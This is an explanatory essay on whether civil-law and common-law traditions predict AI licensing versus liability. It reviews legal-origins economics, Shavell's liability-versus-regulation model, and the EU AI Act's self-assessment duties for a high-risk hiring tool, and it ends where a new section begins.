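# Do civil-law and common-law traditions predict whether a country licenses AI or relies on liability?

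## Two legal families and two ways to control a risky product

Comparative lawyers sort most national legal systems into two large families. Common law developed in England and spread with the British Empire. Civil law descends from Roman law and reached much of the rest of the world in French and German versions. Economists who study these families, under the name "legal origins", have found that civil-law countries tend to regulate business more heavily. In one comparison of 85 countries, those with French-derived law required a new firm to complete more official steps before it could open.

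A government can make a company meet certain requirements before it releases an AI system, or it can let the company release the system and hold it liable in court for any damage. If the legal-origins pattern holds for AI, civil-law countries will require permission before release, and common-law countries will rely on lawsuits to address harm.

The legal scholar Umberto Nizza (2025) offers one version of this idea in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*. He contrasts the European Union, which sets binding rules *ex ante* (before harm occurs), with the United States, which acts *ex post* (afterwards). As evidence, he used software to find the words that carry the most weight in the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and in four executive orders that President Trump issued in 2025. These words included "high-risk", "provider" and "conformity" in the Act,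 and "national", "promote" and "support" in the orders.

That contrast is hard to attribute to legal family. A statute that binds companies and a president's instructions to government departments would be worded differently in any country. Nizza notes that the Biden administration's earlier order, since repealed, resembled the AI Act in its commitment to stress-testing systems before deployment. American policy therefore changed a lot in under two years without any change in legal family. Also, the ex post action he describes is taken by government agencies once a problem has appeared, not by victims suing for damages.

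Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Common law key to regulating generative AI*, address the legal families more directly. They argue that case-by-case judgment may suit generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) better than a broad statute. Their main example is whether the American copyright doctrine of "fair use" lets AI firms train on protected work without paying for it. They reason that a permissive rule can benefit both AI firms and creators when training data are plentiful, but can weaken the incentive to write anything new when data are scarce, as with fresh news. The best rule therefore depends on the market, and courts can adapt as it changes. Their argument is about what countries should do and doesn't establish what they actually do. Neither work tests statistically whether legal family predicts the choice, since Nizza compares only two jurisdictions and Yang and Zhang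 wrote an opinion article without cross-country data.

### Common law and civil law

In a common-law system, appellate judges make binding law by deciding particular disputes, and later courts follow those precedents. In a civil-law system, comprehensive codes and statutes are the main source of law, and legal scholars have a large part in working out what the codes mean. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, classify 150 countries this way. They count 42 as common-law, among them the United States, Canada, Australia and India. The other 108 divide into three branches of civil law:

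- The French branch, with 84 countries, goes back to the codes that Napoleon's government wrote in the early nineteenth century, partly to stop judges from interfering with the state's plans.
- The German branch has 19, including Austria, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea. Its procedures resemble the French ones, but it leaves judges more room to make law.
- The Scandinavian branch has only five members and owes less to Roman law than the other two.

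Few of these countries deliberately chose their legal tradition. Britain gave its law to its colonies. Napoleon's armies took his codes into Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy, and France later extended them to its colonies in Africa and Indochina. Some governments did copy foreign law voluntarily. Japan adopted German law, and the new states of Latin America copied French law after independence, partly because their military leaders admired Napoleon. Soviet power spread a socialist variant through Eastern Europe, and after 1989 most of those countries returned to French or German models.

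Conquest matters to the economists because it helps them separate the law's influence from that of a country's existing political preferences. If a country adopts civil law because its people already favour a strong state, that preference could also explain its heavy regulation. This is less of a problem when an invader imposed the law, though invaders also bring other changes that could affect regulation.

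La Porta and colleagues argue that each legal tradition carries a style of social control, which could explain why it would affect product regulation. In their account, common law supports the outcomes that private parties reach, while civil law replaces them with outcomes the state prefers. They borrow the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška's labels, "dispute resolving" for common law and "policy implementing" for civil law. On this theory, lawyers and officials learn the style in their training and apply it to new problems even after its origins are forgotten, so they should also apply it to a new technology such as AI.

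Common-law parliaments pass many statutes and civil-law judges do a lot of interpreting, so La Porta and colleagues concede that no country is a pure type. But they add that even legislation in a common-law country "expresses the common law way of doing things". Taken far enough, that argument could count any statute as common-law in style, including one that made AI developers apply for a licence. The prediction is therefore worth testing only against a measure that is defined the same way for every country.

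### Two scales

*Ex ante control* means any binding duty a company must meet before it releases or uses a product. *Licensing*, its strictest form, makes release unlawful until a public authority has approved it. *Ex post liability* is a duty, enforced by courts, to compensate people for harm after it has happened.

There are many options between no control and licensing. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes risk regulation as a range from centralised licensing to light-touch self-regulation, and places most early AI rules near the light end. A six-step scale, from 0 to 5, captures more of this variation than asking whether a country "regulates AI".

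| Step | What the law asks before release | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Voluntary guidance | Nothing binding | Official tips on childproofing a kitchen |
| 1. Disclosure | The seller must publish certain facts | The ingredient list on a packet of biscuits |
| 2. Registration or notice | The firm must tell an authority what it is doing, but need not wait for consent | A café owner who enters the business on the local council's register before opening |
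| 3. Binding self-assessment | The maker must check the product against legal requirements and vouch for the result | A European toy maker that checks its own toys and applies the CE safety mark |
| 4. Outside assessment | An independent body must do the checking | The garage inspection that an older car must pass to stay on the road |
| 5. Government approval | A public authority must consent | A new prescription medicine |

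The steps in the upper half of the scale differ in who decides whether a product is acceptable. A toy maker assesses its own product, a car owner needs a pass from someone else (often a private garage), and a drug company needs the state's approval. Each product is scored separately, so one country can be at step 5 for medicines and step 1 for biscuits. A bill that no parliament has passed gets no score because it isn't binding.

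The liability scale has three positions, based on what an injured person has to prove. At the bottom, the victim must prove fault. A pedestrian knocked down by a cyclist, for example, has to show that the cyclist rode carelessly. In the middle, the law makes fault or a defect easier to prove. If a sealed bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, a court may infer that something went wrong at the bottling plant and leave the bottler to rebut that inference. At the top is *strict liability*, which does not depend on carelessness. A demolition firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage, however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the fault rule is the dominant form and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

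A high position on this scale means that a claim is easier to win, but it does not show how heavily a country relies on lawsuits. A country might keep the ordinary fault rule and impose no requirements on developers before release, leaving the courts as its only control.

A fine on an AI company for skipping a pre-release duty enforces ex ante control, so it belongs on the first scale however large it is. It works like the fine for a driver who skips a compulsory vehicle inspection. The driver can be fined without having hit anyone, and the money goes to the state, whereas liability pays the person who was harmed. The fine is meant to make drivers turn up for the inspection.

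### When each tool works

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) sets out an economic theory in which four factors should decide between regulation and liability.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. A firm often understands its product's dangers, and what it would cost to reduce them, better than any official does. Liability then works better, because it leaves the decision to the firm and makes it pay for its mistakes. When a regulator knows more, regulation works better.

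Another factor is the injurer's ability to pay. Economists call an injurer *judgment-proof* if it could not pay for the full harm it might cause. Once a possible court award exceeds everything the firm owns, a larger award does not add to the threat.

Liability also deters less when victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know what hurt them, or each may have lost too little to hire a lawyer. Kaminski thinks AI is prone to this problem because its harms are often spread across society, hard to trace to a cause, or still only risks of future injury. In principle, courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising awards. If injurers pay in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive, as long as the injurer can afford them.

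The last factor is administrative cost. A liability system spends money only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to run all the time. Liability is therefore cheaper to administer when accidents are rare, but regulation is cheaper when harm falls on millions of people who would each need to prove a separate loss.

An invented example shows how much a firm's ability to pay can matter. The firm has assets of $2 billion, and its product has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million would cut that chance to 0.5%.

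For society, the precaution is well worth its $100 million cost. It reduces expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, from $500 million to $250 million.

The firm, however, can never pay more than its $2 billion in assets, so the precaution reduces its expected liability only from $20 million to $10 million. It won't spend $100 million to save $10 million. The firm would need $20 billion in assets for the precaution to break even.

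This calculation assumes strict liability, but the firm would also refuse the precaution under a fault rule. A careful firm would then owe nothing, so taking the precaution would eliminate its entire expected liability. That liability is only $20 million, which is too little to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the general form. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that anyone sues. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*). The two expressions are equal when a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. In the example, *q* was 1. If only half of such disasters led to a suit, the firm's saving under strict liability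 would drop to $5 million.

Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. An insurer that covered the full $50 billion and charged for the expected loss would cut the premium by $250 million if the firm took the precaution, so the firm would take it. But this works only if the insurer can see what precautions its customer takes. If it can't, Shavell warns, compulsory cover further weakens the firm's incentive to take them.

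A regulator could order the precaution, but it would have trouble knowing which firms should take it. If a rival firm's product could do only $10 billion of harm, with the same probabilities, the precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm and still cost $100 million, so it would not be worth taking. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell such firms apart and has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

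That is his argument for using both tools. The regulator sets a floor, lower than it would choose if regulation worked alone, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The combination loses its advantage at the extremes. If every firm can pay and every victim sues, liability is enough. If assets or the odds of a suit are low enough, as with the $2 billion firm, liability adds no care beyond what regulation requires. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, reach a similar view of AI less formally. They argue that prevention matters most for irreversible harms, that responding afterwards lets the law adapt with experience, and that an effective system probably needs both.

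Legal family plays no part in this reasoning. A firm worth $2 billion can't pay for harm beyond that amount, whether it is in Paris or London. Shavell also suggests that societies broadly choose sensibly, leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and heavily regulating serious hazards to health or the environment. If so, the kind of risk should determine the choice, and countries of both families should treat the same product in much the same way.

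### What would count for and against

The legal-family prediction has to explain the evidence better than that rival does. The best evidence for it would be a single product, such as a medical AI system or a *frontier model* (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), that civil-law countries place at step 5 and common-law countries place at steps 0 to 2, with courts in the common-law countries deciding claims for harm. If the civil-law countries mostly placed it at step 3 instead, the evidence would support only a weaker version of the prediction, because they would impose more duties before release but let companies assess their own products without needing permission.

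Several findings would count against the prediction. A common-law government might require approval for an AI system that civil-law governments leave to guidance. Countries in one legal family might be spread across the whole scale, or a single country might move several steps after an election even though its legal family had not changed. The prediction also treats strong prior control and easy claims for victims as alternatives, so a jurisdiction with both, or with little of either, would fit it poorly.

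A country that copies a trading partner's AI law, perhaps to protect its exports, provides only weak evidence about the influence of its own legal tradition. The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, including Ireland, a common-law country, so it counts as one decision by a mostly civil-law bloc rather than 27 separate ones.

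## What cross-country studies found about legal families and regulation

The evidence that civil-law countries regulate business more heavily comes largely from *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002), which counted the official steps needed to open an ordinary company in 85 countries in 1999. The survey is a useful starting point for AI because it covers requirements that a business must meet before it can operate, but very few of them concerned safety.

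### Opening the same company in 85 countries

To make the countries comparable, Djankov and colleagues imagined the same firm in each country, a limited-liability company with local owners, 5 to 50 employees and rented premises in the largest city. They then listed everything the law required before the firm could open.

A step counted only if the founder had to deal with someone outside the firm, such as a government office, a notary or a bank. A shareholders' meeting to adopt the company's articles did not count. Getting a registration certificate in Bulgaria counted as two steps, because the founder had to go to the registry and then pay the fee at a designated bank.

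The researchers worked from official publications, checked them with government agencies and commissioned a report from at least one local law firm per country. They also recorded the minimum number of business days and the official cost, assuming that no official caused delays or asked for a bribe. Where the law offered several routes, they measured the fastest one.

Canada required 2 steps, Italy 16 and the Dominican Republic 21. The average was about 10 steps and 47 business days, at a cost of 47% of a year's income per head.

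Starting a company in France took 15 steps and 53 days. Among other things, the founder had to prove a clean criminal record, get a certificate of marital status from the city hall, deposit the start-up capital, publish a notice in an approved journal and inform the post office. In New Zealand, getting the company's name approved and registering online with the companies registrar and the tax authorities took three days.

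| Country | Legal family in the survey | Steps | Business days | Official cost (% of yearly income per head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Common law | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| United States | Common law | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | Common law | 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| India | Common law | 10 | 77 | 58 |
| Denmark | Scandinavian | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Germany | German | 10 | 42 | 16 |
| Japan | German | 11 | 26 | 12 |
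| South Korea | German | 13 | 27 | 16 |
| France | French | 15 | 53 | 14 |
| Italy | French | 16 | 62 | 20 |
| China | Socialist | 12 | 92 | 14 |

The three rich common-law countries here required far fewer steps than any country in the French or German branch. But Denmark, a civil-law country, required fewer than the United States, and India, a common-law country, required as many as Germany.

### How much legal family explains

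India's high count may have more to do with poverty than with law. The richest quarter of countries required 6.8 steps on average and the rest 11.8, so a fair comparison has to allow for income. La Porta and colleagues did this in their 2008 review with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how far groups differ while holding another factor constant. Their equation, rounded, is:

ln(steps) = 3.44 + 0.69 × French + 0.52 × German − 0.19 × Scandinavian − 0.20 × ln(income per head)

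"French" equals 1 for a country with French-derived law and 0 for any other, and the German and Scandinavian terms work the same way. Common-law countries score 0 on all three, which makes them the baseline. The equation predicts the natural logarithm of the number of steps, so raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the ratio of that group's steps to the baseline's at the same income. The French coefficient is 0.69, and *e* to the power 0.69 is about 2.0, so a French-origin country required about twice as many steps as a common-law country with the same income.

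| Legal family | 2008 coefficient | Steps relative to common law | 95% range for that ratio | 2002 coefficient | Steps relative to common law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.69 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.4 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| German | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.1 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Scandinavian | −0.19 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | −0.01 | 1.0 |
| Socialist | no such group | n/a | n/a | 0.49 | 1.6 |

Neither Scandinavian figure differs from common law by a statistically significant amount. The association with more steps therefore holds for French and German law, but not for civil law as a whole.

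The two sets of figures differ partly because the economists changed how they sorted countries. In 2002 they put current and former communist countries in a separate socialist family. Academics and officials from the former communist countries objected to the label, so in 2008 La Porta and colleagues assigned each one to the family that had most influenced its new commercial laws. The German group was small and had a larger gap than the socialist group, so the countries added to it probably account for much of the fall in its gap from 2.1 to 1.7. La Porta and colleagues report that their main results hold without the reassigned countries.

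Legal family is a strong predictor by the standards of this kind of research. In the 2002 analysis, legal family and income together accounted for 63% of the variation in steps. When Djankov and colleagues replaced it with a measure of a country's politics, such as limits on the executive's power, the share fell to between 24% and 34%.

Legal family is still only a rough guide to any single country. France and the Netherlands both belong to the French branch and had similar incomes, so the 2002 equation predicts about 9 steps for each, but France required 15 and the Netherlands 8. Errors of that size matter more in a prediction about AI, which covers only a handful of governments, than in an average over 85 countries. The average also gives every country equal weight, so former colonies largely determine it.

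A country's position can also change from one field to another. Scandinavian countries made it easy to open a firm but regulated employment heavily. On a labour-law index reported by La Porta and colleagues, which runs from 0.15 to 0.83, they scored 0.40 higher than common-law countries. The gap was smaller for the French branch (0.27) and the German (0.23).

### Paperwork and dangerous products

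A more basic limitation for anyone interested in AI is that the survey's imaginary firm was exempt from all industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones. Djankov and colleagues excluded these requirements to make countries easier to compare, but this left out the approvals that a drug maker or an airline needs, which are the closest parallels to licensing an AI system.

Most of the remaining steps were paperwork. Of the 10.5 steps in the average country, 0.34 concerned health and safety and 0.14 concerned the environment. Both numbers were zero in all eleven countries in the first table, so safety requirements account for none of the difference between the 4 steps in the United States and the 15 in France. Malawi, a former British colony, had the most health and safety steps, with five.

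The survey also counts requirements without measuring how strict they are. A notice to the statistics office, which belongs at step 2 of the prior-control scale, counts the same as a licence that an authority may refuse, which belongs at step 5. A country that required six routine notices would look six times as restrictive as a country with a single licence that almost nobody could get.

Djankov and colleagues found that countries requiring more steps to start a business had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but did not have less pollution, fewer deaths from accidental poisoning or more firms meeting international quality standards. They concluded that entry rules mainly benefit officials, who can demand bribes for permits. If they are right, these rules arose for reasons that have little to do with why a government might want to test an AI system.

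They admit, though, that the legal-origin result does not by itself show that officials regulate to benefit themselves. French-origin countries "might merely be more prepared to deal with market failures than common law countries". If so, the pattern would be more likely to carry over to AI, because officials would be responding to risks and not just serving their own interests.

### Why legal family might affect regulation

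La Porta and colleagues call their account of the two styles of social control Legal Origins Theory. It starts from the idea that every legal system has to guard against both disorder, in which private people and firms harm each other, and abuse of power by the state. A more assertive state can reduce disorder, but it has more opportunity for abuse.

In this account, civil law puts more weight on preventing disorder, and common law on limiting the state. One of its examples of how this shapes the response to a new problem is the Great Depression. The Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Swedish governments replaced their stock markets with forms of state-controlled investment, while the United States introduced deposit insurance and securities regulation to restore confidence in private finance.

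There are two accounts of how the difference arose. The better-known one starts with the English and French revolutions. English judges sided with property owners against the Crown and won lifetime appointments in 1701. Many French judges had bought their posts from the king and were on the losing side of the Revolution. Napoleon then tried to turn judges into "automata" that merely applied his codes. The other account goes back to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. England was peaceful enough to leave disputes to local juries, but powerful French nobles could subvert local justice, so the king needed a centralised system that he could protect.

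Klerman and Mahoney (2007), in *Legal Origin?*, reject the medieval account. They found no attempt to decentralise lawsuits in medieval England, where justice was more centralised than in France until the French Revolution. They argue that the two systems diverged because of political choices made between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries. La Porta and colleagues reply that both accounts predict the same differences today. That is a fair point about prediction, but if politics separated the legal systems, politics could also explain some of the regulation that economists attribute to law.

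The theory must also explain why these attitudes would last for centuries. Besides legal training, La Porta and colleagues point to existing institutions. Napoleon could expand conscription because he had officials in every French village to run it. A state with many inspectors can likewise take on a new task cheaply.

The legal scholar Mark Roe has raised a problem for this theory. Much of the law that protects investors in common-law countries consists of statutes that regulators enforce, and securities regulators there have larger budgets and more staff than those in civil-law countries. An index that La Porta and colleagues use illustrates his point. It measures, from 0 to 1, how much a company must disclose in its prospectus, the document it publishes when it offers shares to the public. Common-law countries required more disclosure before a sale than civil-law countries did. French-origin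 countries scored 0.33 lower than common-law ones, German-origin countries 0.24 lower and Scandinavian countries 0.29 lower.

La Porta and colleagues answer that disclosure rules support private markets and so fit the common-law style. Like their claim about common-law statutes in general, this keeps the theory consistent with the evidence but makes it less useful for predicting AI law. A compulsory safety test could count as supporting the market if it helped buyers trust AI systems, or as replacing it if officials decided which systems reached the public. The theory gives a reasonably clear prediction about government approval, at the top of the prior-control scale, but not about disclosure or testing.

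Legal origins theory also allows for state control in emergencies. La Porta and colleagues say that all countries turn to it in wartime, and that common-law countries also do so in response to other major threats to order, such as terrorism. They cite an argument that the United States was right to build up regulatory agencies in the early twentieth century because large corporations had subverted the courts. A common-law government that licensed AI because it feared a catastrophe would therefore be consistent with the theory, but not with the simpler prediction that common-law countries leave harm to lawsuits.

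### What the court studies measured

There are also cross-country data on the other half of that prediction, which concerns courts. In one study, local lawyers described the legal procedures for collecting on a bounced cheque and for evicting a tenant who has stopped paying. The researchers turned the answers into an index of formalism, meaning how closely the law dictates how a lawsuit must proceed.

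The index of how formal court procedures are for collecting on a bounced cheque ranged from 0.73 to 6.0 across 109 countries. After adjusting for income, La Porta and colleagues found that French-origin countries scored 1.49 points higher than common-law countries, German-origin countries 0.99 higher and Scandinavian countries 0.76 higher. People waited longer for their money in countries with more formal procedures. Another study followed 40 countries from 1950 to 2000 and found no sign that civil-law and common-law countries were becoming more alike.

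They also scored countries from 0 to 1 on whether their constitutional rules treat appeal court rulings as a source of law. French-origin countries scored 0.67 lower than common-law ones. The German gap was 0.29 and the Scandinavian gap was close to zero, and neither was statistically significant. So on the feature that supposedly defines common law, only the French branch clearly differs. The data do not show a reliable difference for the German branch, which includes Germany, Japan and South Korea.

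There is also some evidence from within the United States. La Porta and colleagues cite research showing that the ten states with a civil-law past, those first settled by France, Spain or Mexico, still gave their judges less independence than other states did between 1970 and 1990.

None of these studies covered compensation for injury. A bounced cheque shows who owes the money and how much, but an injured person may struggle to prove either. A country could enforce cheques quickly and still make injury claims very hard to win, so these results don't place any country on the liability scale.

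Slow and formal court procedure may also affect the choice between liability and regulation indirectly. If it discourages victims from suing, it lowers *q*, the chance of a lawsuit in Shavell's model, and liability deters less. Civil-law governments might then regulate in advance because their courts are a weaker substitute, and a special legal style would not be needed to explain it. Djankov and colleagues considered a related defence of heavy entry regulation, that countries with poor courts have no better option. They found that countries requiring more steps to start a business did not have better social outcomes, even after allowing for the quality of courts. This is evidence against entry rules as a remedy for weak courts, but not much evidence about pre-market checks on dangerous products, which they didn't measure.

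### Is it really the law?

Critics have mostly accepted that the legal families differ but disputed the cause. The effects of legal tradition are hard to distinguish from other effects of colonisation, because British administrators brought schools as well as common law. Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues (2011), in *Legal Origin or Colonial History?*, note that where a country did not choose its legal system, its legal origin almost perfectly matches the identity of its coloniser. To separate the two, they looked at exceptions, such as countries with French-derived law that were colonised by Belgium, Italy or the Netherlands.

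The economists' own evidence supports the colonial explanation. La Porta and colleagues report that common-law countries had far more years of schooling than French-origin ones between 1960 and 2000, even at the same income, and that the apparent effect of legal origin on economic growth weakens when they control for schooling. Bradford, Chang and colleagues (2020) report in *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* that Klerman and colleagues found Britain's colonies were already richer than France's when they were colonised.

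Colonial policy can't fully explain the entry survey's results, since it doesn't account for why Italy required 16 steps and Britain 5, although Britain is only one country. For the many former colonies in the sample, the survey cannot show whether the extra steps came from French law or from French administration. That matters less for predicting where AI licences will appear than for explaining them, as either could produce the same pattern.

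Other critics argue that legal family is a proxy for twentieth-century politics. In their account, the families that owned large firms in continental Europe allied with organised labour after war or economic crisis, won elections, and wrote laws to protect themselves from outsiders, including rules that made it harder to start a competing firm. Roe adds that wartime destruction pushed politics in this direction, and that the United States kept lighter rules because it escaped the worst of the destruction.

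La Porta and colleagues tested this by adding political measures to the regression for entry steps:

- Among democracies, they allowed for proportional representation, an electoral system that critics link to the political demands of labour. French-origin countries still required 2.4 times as many steps as common-law countries.
- They allowed for the share of years between 1928 and 1995 in which left-wing or centrist parties held power. The ratio was 2.0.
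- They allowed for the share of workers in trade unions. The ratio was again 2.0.

None of the three political measures had a statistically significant effect of its own on entry steps. La Porta and colleagues also examined autocracies separately, since voters there could not have produced the alliance that the critics describe. French-origin autocracies still required about 1.6 times as many steps as common-law ones, but the ratio for German-origin ones fell to 1.1 and was no longer significant.

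This is good evidence that French legal origin is not just a proxy for left-wing politics, but it doesn't make politics unimportant. In the same tests, countries with more years of left-wing or centrist government had stricter labour laws and more state-owned banks. The measure of politics is also a 67-year average, so it can't show a change of policy after one election, such as the shift in American AI policy between Biden and Trump that Nizza describes.

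Roe's argument about the war had weaker support. He found that, among 24 mostly rich countries, those whose economies grew least between 1913 and 1945 later had fewer firms with widely dispersed shareholders. La Porta and colleagues found no such relationship when they used a different measure of ownership and 34 countries. Both tests concerned shareholding, not permission to open a business.

Culture is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. La Porta and colleagues added eleven cultural measures, one at a time, to a regression on creditors' rights, and concluded that culture did little to weaken the effect of legal origin. The French effect stayed significant with every measure except uncertainty avoidance, which reflects how uncomfortable people in a society are with unpredictable situations. With that measure included, the French effect shrank to −0.45 and was no longer significant,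 compared with −0.86 to −1.01 for the other measures available for the same number of countries. Uncertainty avoidance was not significant either, so the test can't separate its effect from that of legal origin. But it is relevant to licensing, because people who dislike uncertainty have an obvious reason to want products checked before release.

The study *Open Borders for Business?* also points to culture. It found strong evidence that more individualist societies put fewer barriers in front of foreign companies, and that culture made more difference in common-law countries. Legal family and culture may therefore work together, and neither may be the sole cause of differences in regulation.

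### Errors in the data and changes over time

Much of this literature began with a claim that common-law countries protect investors better. Bradford and colleagues report that the legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the laws behind that claim and corrected mistakes in how the economists had scored them, after which the link between legal origin and investor protection disappeared. La Porta and colleagues say they have since fixed their errors and adopted less ambiguous measures, and that the results became stronger. Spamann's corrections don't affect the entry survey, which used separate data, but they show how much a finding of this kind can depend on how researchers score a few dozen statutes.

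Researchers have a similar dispute about history. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that in 1913 the stock markets of French-origin countries were worth 66% of GDP on average, against 53% in common-law countries. By 1999 the average was 74% in French-origin countries and 130% in common-law countries. The common-law lead emerged only in the twentieth century, but legal families are much older, so it is hard to see how they could explain it.

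La Porta and colleagues checked the 1913 figures and found that Cuba's, the highest at 219%, included bonds. Counting only shares reduced it to 33%, which alone lowered the French-origin average to 47%, below the common-law figure. They found similar problems with Egypt's figure. They accept that the gap widened greatly during the century, and attribute this to how differently countries in the two families responded to war and depression. By their account, then, the effect of a legal family depends on what happens to a country, and can be small for decades.

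The gap in entry rules may not have lasted either. The World Bank began publishing yearly comparisons based on this research. The French government complained of "Anglo-Saxon bias" in them, but many governments responded with reforms. La Porta and colleagues report that 55 countries made it cheaper to start a business or obtain a licence in 2005 and 2006. Their regression uses counts from 1999, so the twofold French gap predates these reforms.

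La Porta and colleagues think a country can simplify its entry rules without disturbing its legal tradition, so they see no conflict between such reforms and their theory. But if a government can drop half its procedures after a poor result in a World Bank report, its legal family had little influence on those procedures. That makes entry rules a weak guide to deeper differences between legal traditions. In labour law, by contrast, one study that La Porta and colleagues cite found that common-law and civil-law countries had moved further apart since 1970, as Britain removed protections for workers and France added them.

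### Old law and new law

AI law is new, so the most relevant test may be whether legal family predicts other recent laws. Bradford and colleagues tested this in 91 countries by comparing property law, an old field, with antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and price-fixing. Most countries with antitrust laws adopted them after 1990.

The researchers broke each field into yes-or-no questions, 170 for property and 91 for antitrust. One property question, for example, was whether someone can come to own land by occupying it for long enough. They measured how closely each pair of countries' answers matched, using a correlation that runs from −1 (all answers opposite) to +1 (all answers identical). Albania and Vietnam gave the same answer to 121 of the 170 property questions, a correlation of 0.45.

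The 91 countries form 4,095 pairs, and in 1,816 of them both countries have the same legal origin. In property law, the average correlation was 0.34 for pairs that shared an origin and 0.27 for pairs that did not. In antitrust law, it was 0.43 for both groups.

Bradford and colleagues then controlled for distance, shared borders and general differences between countries. A shared legal origin raised the property correlation by 0.09, enough to move a typical pair from the middle of the ranking to about the top quarter. It raised the antitrust correlation by only 0.01. The results were similar when they grouped countries by coloniser instead, and they could not tell whether coloniser or legal origin mattered more.

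Their explanation is that countries now learn law from different places. In the nineteenth century, a government drafting a property code looked to its coloniser or to a country with the same legal tradition. By the 1990s, governments of any tradition drafting an antitrust law looked to the European Union or the United States, the leading regulators in the field. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where a small country has even fewer existing laws to copy.

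The test measures whether laws are alike, not whether they are strict, which limits its relevance to AI. The sample also has 57 French-origin countries and only 13 common-law ones, so of the 1,816 pairs that share an origin, 1,596 are French-origin and just 78 are common-law. The antitrust result therefore mainly shows that French-origin countries resemble each other no more than they resemble other countries. Common-law countries could still have chosen lighter rules as a group, and this kind of comparison might miss it.

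## The EU AI Act and what a developer must do before release

Most EU member states have civil-law systems, but the AI Act seems to fit the legal-family prediction only partly. It is long and detailed, bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on *high-risk systems* and leaves most other AI almost alone. But it lets most developers of high-risk systems check their own products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, before any had taken effect.

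### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a company builds software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight fields, including employment, education and policing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, includes CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk uses in *AI Act*, its online summary of the law.

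Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only put every CV into the same layout might qualify. Its developer would decide this alone, but would have to write down the reasons and register the system (Articles 6(4) and 49(2)). The ranking tool doesn't qualify because it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them.

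Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out what the company must do while it designs the tool:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management system. The company has to identify what could go wrong, including through foreseeable misuse, and reduce those risks. It must test the tool before release against measures and thresholds that it fixed in advance.
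- **Article 10** requires training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If the company trained its tool on past hires at Spanish warehouses, it would struggle to show that the data suit nurses in Poland. It must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on them.
- **Articles 11 and 12** require technical documentation, written before release, and automatic logs of what the tool does.
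- **Article 13** requires instructions that tell employers how accurate the tool is and when it is likely to go wrong.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, overrule its ranking and stop it, and must stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

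These articles leave out many specifics, such as a maximum error rate for a hiring tool or a test for whether data are "sufficiently representative". Technical standards, written by European standards organisations at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply them. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to have met the requirements they cover (Article 40).

The tool must then pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets all these requirements. For a hiring tool, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", which means that the company does the checking itself, with no outside reviewer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, another law firm's copy of the rules, the company verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its development process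 matches that documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance (Article 47). It adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the tool digitally (Article 48), and enters itself and the tool in an EU database that the public can search (Articles 49 and 71). It can then start selling without waiting for a reply.

After release, the company must keep collecting data on how the tool performs (Article 72) and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days (Article 73). Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that illegally disadvantaged women could count as one. If the company changes the tool substantially, it must assess the tool again (Article 43(4)). Employers' duties include putting competent people in charge of oversight and telling applicants that they use the tool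 (Article 26).

The hiring tool is at step 3 of the prior-control scale, binding self-assessment. Registration alone would put it at step 2. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to release the tool, but if it skips these duties, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If the company wants to test an unfinished version on real applicants outside a supervised testing programme, Article 60 requires it to submit a plan to a national authority and get approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. A six-month trial can therefore be at step 5 even though the finished product is at step 3.

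### When someone else must check the system

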